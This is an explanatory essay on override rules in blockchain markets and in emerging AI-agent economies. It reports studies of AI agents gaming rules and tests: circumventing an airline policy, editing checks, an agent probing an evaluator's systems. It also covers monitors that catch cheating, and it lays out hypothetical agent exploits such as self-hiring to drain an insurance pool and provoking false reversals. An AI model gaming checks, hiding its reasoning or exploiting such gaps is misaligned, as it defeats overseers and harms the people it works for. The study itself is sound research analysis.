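In *The forking effect* (2023), Şoiman, Mourey and colleagues examined 85 bitcoin forks between 2015 and 2020. They expected the forks to raise bitcoin's price, because holders usually received new coins for free. They found no significant effect on returns, but the price was more volatile for three days after a fork. This is weak evidence that forking alone does not alarm investors. These forks mostly launched new currencies and left bitcoin's own ledger as it was, whereas a fork like the one in 2016 takes coins from a particular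 account.

*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) reports larger price changes around three other events. Bitcoin fell by about 27% around China's mining ban, and ether by about 21% around Ethereum's switch from miners to validators. Solana's currency fell by about 24% when the hosting company Hetzner shut out the chain's validators. But each estimate covers one currency over 121 days, without a comparison group. Hetzner acted in early November 2022, days before the collapse of the exchange FTX, which had close ties to Solana, so much of the fall in Solana's currency probably had little to do with Hetzner.

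Elem and Talmon include the cost of an unused emergency power in their model, but they do not measure it. They multiply a system's market value by a discount the designer must supply, then adjust the result for public sentiment. At the average sentiment they found, this adjustment changes the cost by less than 3%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed discount. They acknowledge that such quantities are more useful for organising a decision than for making precise estimates.

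A limited literature search found no causal estimate of how expecting an override affects the number of exploits, how carefully builders work or what depositors choose. Comparing chains that intervene with chains that don't would be misleading, because small chains with a few important platforms are more likely to intervene and also differ in other ways. Studies of bounties and safe-harbour agreements have a similar problem, since the platforms that adopt them may already be more careful.

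The power to pause Balancer's older pools expired on dates fixed in advance, so researchers could test whether users valued that protection by comparing deposits around those dates with deposits in similar pools that could still be paused. If deposits fell when the power expired, users presumably valued it. No change could mean that they did not care or that they had never noticed the date.

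## AI agents that find permitted but unintended strategies

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, can now read rules closely, find a gap and decide to exploit it, which normally takes a person. They sometimes do this when nobody has asked them to. Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system meets the stated objective or rule while defeating its purpose. The person who gave the agent its task often loses out.

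*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes some early examples that DeepMind researchers collected in 2020. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles picking up bonuses and never finished the race. Simple systems like this found gaps by trial and error, without understanding the purpose of a race. Current language models can usually state the purpose of a rule, so ignorance explains less of their behavior.

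### The ticket that nobody could change

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic tested the model on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs from the company Sierra. In one part, the model works for an airline under a written policy, and a second model plays the customers. The policy prohibited changes to flights in basic economy, the cheapest class, and the test's designers expected the agent to refuse such requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its published report on the model, describes how the agent got around the ban:

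1. The policy let passengers change their cabin class, even from basic economy.
2. It also let passengers in the higher classes change their flights.
3. The agent therefore upgraded the customer, who paid the difference, and then changed the flight.
4. It could also move the customer back down afterwards.

A model handling flight bookings for simulated customers found ways around a restriction on modifications, though nobody had told it to look for loopholes. In one case it wrote in its reasoning, "This would be within policy!" In others it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". When one customer needed a different flight after a death in the family, the model described the situation as heartbreaking in its reasoning.

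Whether this was clever service or a breach depends on how the flight was changed. Upgrading and staying in the higher class is easy to defend, because the customer buys a more expensive ticket that includes the right to change flights. Moving back down afterwards is much closer to an exploit, because the customer ends up with a basic economy ticket on a different flight, which the policy was meant to prevent. Cancelling and rebooking is harder to judge without knowing what the customer loses by cancelling.

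The agent was also working for the airline, whereas the DAO attacker did not work for anyone in the fund. A clerk who helps customers get around an employer's rule does so at the employer's expense, and a human clerk who was unsure could have asked a supervisor.

The low mark isn't conclusive. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline test and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic had corrected, but the corrections addressed several faults besides the loopholes. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the test's predecessor. Anthropic saw the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent changes by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes.

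### Tests that an agent can pass only by cheating

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, designed a test that leaves less room for reasonable disagreement than the airline case. They took programming tasks with written descriptions and automatic checks, and altered the checks to contradict the descriptions. In one task the correct answer was 2, but the altered check required 3. They instructed the models to follow the description, leave the checks alone and stop if they found a contradiction. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

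GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the tasks from large software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when two checks contradicted each other. On short puzzles with one wrong answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some models edited the checks despite a ban on doing so. Others obeyed the ban but still defeated the checks, for example by creating a value that counted as equal to anything it was compared with.

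Newer models still do this. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed hidden checks. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model could complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. Anyone who scores such a test has to decide whether to accept a result that the software accepted, which is a version of the dispute over The DAO.

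In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests in which models have to break into simulated computer systems within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to go outside those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In one task that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

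Programming and hacking tasks may encourage this behaviour, so it matters whether agents also bend rules in other tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some tasks in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two 2025 versions of Claude did so least often.

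Tests that resemble a market are rarer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test by the security firm Aikido in which an agent used a flaw in a gym's booking system in 9 of 10 runs. Using that flaw is similar to exploiting a smart contract, but Aikido tested only one agent on one made-up application, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off.

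These rates probably overstate how often agents bend rules in ordinary work, because an agent that can't complete a task honestly can only cheat or fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring found the model working around permission checks or safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce flagged nearly 2% of real coding sessions for flagrant or highly consequential misconduct, such as false claims of success. The two figures cover different behaviour, so neither gives a general rate.

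It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

### Three causes and their remedies

An agent may exploit a rule because it misreads the rule's purpose, because its training rewarded following the letter of the rule even though it can state the purpose correctly, or because it treats the gap between the rule's wording and its purpose as fair to use.

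There is some evidence that models misread the rules. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding, and if so, clearer rules should help. On the short puzzles in ImpossibleBench, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same wording. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that their warnings named the exact trick to avoid, but someone deploying an agent often wouldn't know the trick in advance.

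Misunderstanding what users want can't explain every case. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models showed awareness that their behaviour was not what users wanted, and rejected such strategies when asked about them. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well during training, including tricks.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by comparing four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to its starting value. The average rise was 301% in programming settings, which resemble much of the training, and 43% elsewhere. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 received conflicting information about what its users wanted and what its automatic grader would reward. As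 training went on, the model increasingly did what the grader would reward.

When this is the cause, developers have to change the training. They can repair faulty tasks so that tricks earn no reward, but models often find other tricks. When the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked commands that gave access to answers, its agents tried other commands. Developers can also penalise models whose written reasoning mentions cheating, but Rogero warns that this can teach them to hide the reasoning and continue cheating.

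In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting faults is acceptable. The model is then rewarded for something it was permitted to do, and doesn't learn to disobey. Anthropic found that this made models that learned to cheat less likely to develop other misconduct, such as deception and sabotage. Nobody fully understands why it works, and later research found gaps in its protection. Anthropic's written principles for Claude also permit unintended strategies in faulty training tasks. In tests of how models view those principles, Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other model to edit that passage.

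The agent in the airline test is probably an example of the third cause. It had noticed what the ban was for, or at least what it covered, and treated the remaining routes as available. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* studied this more directly in 2025, using models that are now old. In one experiment, an agent had to keep as many gold rings as possible but also comply with a user who asked for "some". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away one item in 318 of 480 such trials, although it correctly predicted that users wanted more than one. It did so even when it had 10,000 items. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to satisfy both instructions.

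An agent that thinks it has done nothing wrong has no reason to report its exploit, so someone else needs to check its work. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the models cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made honest work harder. Making the tests impossible to edit did less harm to honest work, but models could still cheat in other ways. ImpossibleBench also used other models to look for cheating. They caught 86% to 89% of it on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on large projects, where people most need help detecting it.

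Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by flagging it for a person. This option worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows this result and several attempts to solve the problem through wording. The Claude figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, and Rogero reproduces the METR figures.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
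|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording, short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to flag the task for a person, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person, large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Instruction not to cheat, impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Instruction not to cheat, impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
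| Instruction not to cheat, impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 31.6% |
| Instruction not to cheat, impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Request to use only methods the designer likely intended | Tested by METR in 2025 | 80% | 95% |

The last row is the most worrying because it contains the plainest request to follow the spirit of a task. The round percentages suggest that METR did few runs, so the increase may be due to chance. Still, the request clearly didn't solve the problem.

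A remedy can work without revealing the cause. Clearer wording fixed the airline case even though the agent had probably not misread the policy, because stating the purpose explicitly also makes it clear that an agent shouldn't exploit gaps. A failed instruction is more informative, because if an agent knows the purpose, has clear orders to respect it and still games the task, the most likely explanation is its training.

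### Agents that obey the law

An agent could also follow the law, not only the rules of its task. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that expert-level agents will be able to do many things that would be illegal if a person did them, and that developers should design agents to obey human laws. In a critical assessment, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) writes that this proposal ranks legal compliance above the agent's other objectives. The agent would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

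The proposal matters most when the person giving orders wants the law broken. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account of the proposal only a first step.

A law-following agent would be most useful where a platform's rules don't address an action and the law is clear. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so such an agent should refuse to join a cartel even if the market's rules allow it. The law would give it much less guidance on new kinds of exploit. An agent deciding in April 2023 whether to send the Peraire-Bueno brothers' false header would have had to predict a ruling that came more than three years later, after a jury had failed to agree.

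An agent can also exploit the wording of a law. In another experiment, models applied an invented tax rule of the form "A and B or C", which has two readings. The researchers then swapped the tax rates, so that the reading that had given the lower tax now gave the higher one. The larger models tended to choose whichever reading gave the lower tax. Many of them said that the government would prefer people to pay less, so they may not have seen this as defeating the law's purpose. In a card game with similarly ambiguous rules, the stronger models correctly predicted what their opponent wanted but still tended to choose the reading that earned them more points.

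Following the letter of the law is therefore not enough. An agent that follows its spirit needs discretion to decide what a rule is for and whether it covers the present case, which makes the agent harder for others to predict. Suppose two firms' agents agree on a penalty for breaking a deal. An agent that follows the letter imposes the penalty whenever the written condition is met, but one that follows the spirit may waive a penalty it considers unfair. This can undermine the deal, just as a court that voids penalties can. The other firm can read the contract, but no one can yet reliably predict from a model's internal workings how it will judge an unforeseen case.

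However, an agent that follows the letter of a rule isn't fully predictable either. The airline's managers would have been less surprised by an agent that respected the aim of their policy than by one that searched its wording for a workaround. Discretion can make an agent more predictable where a rule has a gap, although it makes the agent less predictable where the rule is clear.

A possible compromise is to let the agent stop when it thinks an action would defeat a rule's purpose, but never let it take an action that the text forbids. Other parties could then rely on the text as a limit on what the agent may do, and the agent would refer doubtful cases to a person, much as the models in ImpossibleBench could. Such an agent would sometimes be too cautious. It would keep Fuller's memorial truck out of the park until someone gave permission, and it might withhold a penalty that the other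 side was entitled to. A dishonest party could also invent doubts to delay a payment, so the arrangement needs a person who can answer quickly and has no stake in the result.

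## Rules and override in institutions for AI agents

When an agent refers doubtful cases to a person, it needs an institution to choose that person, hold the money until the person answers and decide who pays if the answer is wrong. Researchers have proposed many such institutions since 2025, and companies have begun to publish standards for payments between agents. Most put identity, permissions and records in code but let people decide who should bear a loss.

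### What the proposals put in code

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to drivers. Training makes drivers safer, but a road system also needs traffic lights and licence plates. The paper's equivalent of a licence plate is identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company. Their identity can stay hidden until someone needs it, for example to sue.

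Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, such as a payment it made after an attacker hijacked it. Two users could agree that a neutral monitor may reverse a trade if one agent "jailbroke" the other, meaning it tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. Code would carry out the reversal, but they leave open when a reversal is justified and who is liable. They also warn of moral hazard, and suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

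In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned with speed. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many people blame on automated trading. They propose that AI overseers watch the market and enforce simple rules, while automated adjudicators place temporary holds on suspicious transactions. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases. They think the law should treat a group of coordinated agents as one entity for liability, like a company.

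The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies dangers as miscoordination, conflict or collusion, and lists commitment and trust among seven risk factors. It does not design an institution. Cooperation and collusion can be enforced by the same kind of agreed penalty, so an authority would have to tell them apart.

Several papers from 2026 try to build something closer to a legal system. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) traces the long history of this approach to "electronic institutions" that enforced rules on software agents without looking inside them. *Institutional AI* (2026) puts the rules in a public "governance graph", and a program monitors the agents and applies the sanctions listed there. A second *Institutional AI* paper (2026), on price-fixing agents, distinguishes hard limits on what agents can do, penalties for what they have done,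 and a procedure for revising the rules. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds a judicial body that hears appeals and records precedents, partly to help agents that were wrongly punished.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical dispute in which an agent blocked a €340,000 payment because of an old press report about the recipient. Three people have 72 hours to decide the dispute and can read a tamper-proof record of the agent's reasoning. They find that the agent applied the written rule correctly. But the recipient's complaint was that the report was out of date, so the record could prove what the agent did but not whether the rule was good.

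*The Agent Economy* (2026) comes closest to "code is law", arguing that the smart contract should serve as "the judge and the executioner" because nobody can sue an agent. But a victim can often sue the agent's owner, so the inability to sue an agent is a reason to identify its owner. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reprints a post in which an agent advertised its own "complete legal system", which combined an escrow contract and a program that limits spending with arbitrators who stake collateral.

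### What payment and registry standards do about disputes

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and according to AP2's website, it was later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who will be away during a purchase signs a "mandate" that sets limits on it, such as its price. The agent finds something within those limits and signs a second mandate for it. The merchant's software checks the two mandates against each other using ordinary code, not a language model. The merchant and the payment processor then return signed receipts.

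In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each side approved. The specification explicitly excludes the process for resolving disputes. Earlier AP2 material acknowledged that payments by agents create "ambiguity around transaction liability". PayPal, which plans to use the protocol, says that the user, merchant or card issuer is accountable, not the agent. Refunds therefore depend on existing arrangements, such as the American law that lets customers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Those arrangements may not help a user whose agent bought something useless that met every limit, because the signed evidence would favour the merchant.

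Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard is a set of public registries for agents. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it. One registry gives each agent an identity, another stores clients' ratings from 0 to 100, and a third records independent checks of its work. The standard doesn't cover payments, and it leaves penalties for dishonest checkers to the services that employ them. An agent that receives a complaint can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund, but the standard doesn't force it to give a refund.

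The standard warns that fake clients can inflate an agent's ratings. Its agent identities are transferable tokens, so an owner could presumably build a good record and then sell the identity to someone who plans an exploit.

In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, a developer describes a service called AgentChain that adds some of the missing enforcement. The client puts payment in escrow, the agent doing the work locks up collateral, and anyone may challenge the result. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a program of four billion steps. The contract checks that step and penalises the loser. This process can prove that a program ran correctly, but it would not detect an exploit like the one against The DAO, whose program did run correctly.

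The start-up SwarmSync.AI has written much more detailed rules, published as an Internet-Draft, *ADRP* (Stone, 2026). Internet-Drafts are working documents that carry no official endorsement and expire after six months, as this one did in October 2026. Under the rules, code settles questions such as whether a signature is valid, while arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough. Agents can flag a problem, but only their owners, or delegates the owners have authorised, can file a dispute.

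| | Disputes up to $1,000 | Larger disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel of AI models | A panel of people |
| Time to decide | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Money stays in escrow for | 7 days | 21 days |
| Filing fee | 10%, up to $100 | 10%, from $50 to $1,000 |
| If the panel misses its deadline | The buyer gets a refund | The buyer gets a refund |

The cap on the fee is a weakness because a buyer could contest a $1 million contract for $1,000 and tie up the seller's money for up to three weeks. The default refund also rewards a buyer who can slow the panel down, although the draft limits the evidence to 20 files.

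### How agents differ from human users

Agents can read all of the code, act faster than humans can review, copy themselves easily, and base their strategy on the override rule. Each of these abilities affects the four positions on who should make the final decision.

| Difference | Code is final | Operators may override | Courts may override | Agreed arbitrators decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read all the code | Stronger claim of consent | Less reason to rescue a capable agent | Easier to show that an exploiter knew | Stronger claim of consent |
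| Agents outpace review | More damage before a repair | Works only with automatic holds | Can still make the owner pay later | Works only if payment waits |
| Copying is cheap | Rules can bind every copy | Freezing one account achieves less | Needs a known owner | Needs a bond, since bans achieve little |
| Agents plan around override | Gives them a simple rule to rely on | Discretion is hard to predict | Vague standards are harder to game | Precise standards are easier to game |

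The argument from consent is stronger when agents can read and test a whole contract before paying in than it was for The DAO's investors. But the owner who bears the loss usually hasn't read the contract, and telling an agent to buy computing time doesn't obviously mean accepting every flaw in the seller's code. Agents also differ in ability. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users, and such agents would probably find more flaws too.

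Agents' ability to read the rules also makes it harder for an exploiter to plead ignorance. In the Quoine case, the Singapore court had to consider what a programmer knew months before a trade, but an agent may have written down its reasoning seconds before. That record could serve as evidence, as Eisenberg's private messages did, unless training has taught the agent to hide its reasoning.

Because agents act so fast, preventing a harmful move is usually better than reversing it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested prevention in a simulated town of ten agents that could steal, punch and set fires. All ran on Grok models, which had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. When the shared rules blocked every criminal action, there were no crimes in eight runs, despite 124 attempts. This is good evidence for putting known limits in code. But the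 rules could block only actions that someone had listed as crimes, so they would miss exploits, which are moves nobody thought to list.

The same experiments show how penalties can fail. One agent, Anchor, had instructions to create conflict. In one study it received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the typical offender committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time after being sanctioned. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that agents may not respond to punishment as people do, but their figures allow a simpler explanation. An act of intimidation gained 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but other agents reported only about a third of crimes. The average penalty per crime was therefore about 69 points, so an agent that only weighed gains against losses would also have kept offending.

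Other agents may have responded to the threat of punishment. They committed 11 crimes when they were told that any reported crime would be proven, and 28 when they were told only that it might be proven. The numbers are small, and the method of proof changed along with the prompt.

Copying creates a different problem, because an owner can respond to a ban by starting another copy. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) therefore treats penalties on agents without memory mainly as a way to contain them, for instance by slowing them down, and keeps the deployer responsible. Copies can also multiply an allowance. In an example from *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units produces two successors. If each inherits its permissions, together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang's ledger instead divides the original allowance between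 them. Revoking the original agent's authority also stops its descendants, and restoring an old version of an agent doesn't restore money the agent has spent.

The rules also have to define what a copy of an agent is. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulates a market in which a copy is a new independent supplier, a tool licensed by its owner, or a successor that takes on its source's commitments but not its money. The agents complete the same 64 tasks identically under all three arrangements, but different parties owe and receive payment. If a copy carries out an exploit, treating it as an independent supplier could leave the original's bond untouched, while a rule based on succession might make both responsible.

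Courts can avoid some of these puzzles by acting against the owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "A-corp", a company owned by people and run by AI agents. Every official act would need the company's digital certificate, and a court could seize the company's money and computing power. They expect the agents to obey the law because losing those resources would frustrate the agents' goals. This seems plausible for an agent with long-term plans, but less so for one whose only goal is to finish a single task.

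Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "automated companies" in May 2026. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel and colleagues approve of making such companies pay for harm their agents cause, but object that the bill has no registry or keys to show which company an agent belongs to. According to a law article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a company run entirely by agents might also have an owner to sue but nobody who can explain what happened. Other nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace.

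People already plan around override, as the Binance thief did. Agents could do this more systematically by working out the largest transfer that would escape review. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found little sign of such planning, even when the organisation running the town's platform cheated. Agents from the other organisations filed 24 complaints on the second day, up from 3 on the first, although the platform rejected every one. More capable agents, or agents told how the platform worked, might behave differently.

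If agents can predict exactly when an override will happen, they can rely on agreed penalties but can also design exploits that stay just inside the limits. Vague standards make both harder. One compromise is to specify who may intervene, when and with how much money, but leave some room for judgment about what counts as an exploit.

### One design from exploit to appeal

In an imaginary market built on that compromise, firms' agents buy and sell computing time. The contract pays a seller when a job starts, and a shared insurance pool refunds the buyer if the job is never finished.

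| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Bond | Each firm deposits $300,000, which covers all its agents and their copies |
| Delay | A firm can withdraw $100,000 a day immediately, and anything above that waits 48 hours |
| Standard for reversal | A panel may undo a gain only if no reasonable participant could have accepted the move, and may not undo an agreed penalty |
| Freeze | Any two of three keyholders can hold up to $2 million in total for five days, unless the panel extends it |
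| Appeal | Each side may appeal once, to a new panel of people |
| Liability | The firm owes whatever its agents took, even beyond the bond |

A firm called Alder tells its agent to cut the cost of computing. The agent reads the contract and finds no rule against a firm hiring itself.

1. The agent makes a copy, which offers a job for $50,000. The agent buys the job, and the copy starts it, collects the payment and gives up. The pool then refunds the agent's $50,000, so Alder has its own money back and $50,000 of the pool's.
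2. The two repeat this until they have done it 20 times, which takes less than a minute. Alder is now $1 million richer.
3. The agent withdraws $100,000 immediately. Its request for the other $900,000 has to wait 48 hours.
4. An hour later, monitoring software reports that the pool has shrunk. Two keyholders freeze the $900,000.
5. The panel meets the next day. Alder argues that the contract refunds every unfinished job. The panel replies that the pool insures buyers against losses, and Alder had none because it was also the seller. It returns the $900,000 to the pool and takes the missing $100,000 from Alder's bond.
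6. The panel also takes the remaining $200,000 of the bond as a penalty. Alder appeals because no employee had ordered the exploit. The new panel rejects the appeal, since the firm agreed to answer for its agents.

The bond and the delay are ordinary code, the keyholders are operators, and the panel is a form of arbitration. Courts matter if these fail. If nobody had noticed the exploit for two days, the full $1 million would have left. The bond would have covered only $300,000, and the pool's users would have had to sue Alder for the other $700,000.

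The bond is also a fairly weak deterrent. A successful exploit earns $1 million and a failed one costs $200,000, so attempting one is worthwhile unless the chance of reversal is at least about 83%. A court that could fine Alder a further $800,000 would lower that threshold to 50%.

An agent that had read these rules would have several ways to game them:

| Part | How an agent could game it | Partial remedy |
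|---|---|---|
| Bond | Exploit the pool through a newly bought firm with a good record | Require a new bond and a waiting period after a sale |
| Delay | Take $90,000 a day and never join the queue, or sell its place in the queue to an innocent firm | Limit a month's immediate withdrawals to the size of the bond, and ban such sales |
| Standard for reversal | Begin with many tiny self-hires, so that the practice looks customary | Ignore customs that nobody else could have noticed |
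| Freeze | Stage a decoy exploit that uses up the $2 million limit before the real one | Reserve part of the limit for later incidents |
| Appeal | Appeal a hopeless case to keep a rival's money locked up | Make the loser pay for the delay |
| Liability | Work for a company that owns nothing except its bond | Require insurance and the names of the human owners |

Most of these remedies make the market slower or more expensive for honest firms. The monthly limit, for example, would let a firm withdraw only $300,000 a month without delay, although it may earn that much in a day.

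### Provoking a false reversal

An agent could also use the override to take money from someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose it buys $400,000 of computing time, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $100,000. The agent deliberately leaves an obvious mistake in its buying program, so that the seller appears to have exploited it. If the price rises, the agent keeps the deal. If the price falls, it complains, and the panel reverses the trade 60% of the time. The agent gains about $30,000 on average from a trade that would otherwise break even on average.

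Charging for failed complaints would stop this only if the charge reached $150,000, which would also deter an honest firm with an equally strong case. A short deadline is better. People may need days to notice that a trade went wrong, but an agent can check it at once, so the market could require complaints within ten minutes of a trade. The price will usually have moved very little by then. Claims on the insurance pool would need a longer deadline, because its users may not see every withdrawal.

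The monitor suggested by Chan and colleagues has a similar weakness, since an agent that regrets a trade could falsely claim that the other side had jailbroken it. They list the abuse of rollbacks as an open question. An exploiter could also send stolen money to a competitor to get the keyholders to freeze the competitor's account. The number of complaints may also grow. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that agents will use the courts themselves, for instance to demand refunds from suppliers, and an agent can write thousands of plausible claims with almost no effort. Stone's rule that only owners can file disputes would help if owners read the claims before signing them.

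False complaints are most dangerous when the judge is dishonest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform. When that organisation cheated, it ignored 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. In another version, each organisation kept its own copy of the record, and a conviction needed confirmation from every organisation except the accused's. In that version, none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

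Two of the researchers designed the protocol that keeps these records, and all three designed its rule system and scripted the cheating. The result shows that the design works against a single cheat using known methods. Two organisations lying together could apparently still convict an agent of the third. An action also needed approval from every other organisation, so any one of them could have blocked honest business by refusing.

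The computing market has a similar weakness. If its three keyholders worked for rival firms, any two could freeze the third firm's money for five days, which might be long enough to make it miss a payment and lose its customers.
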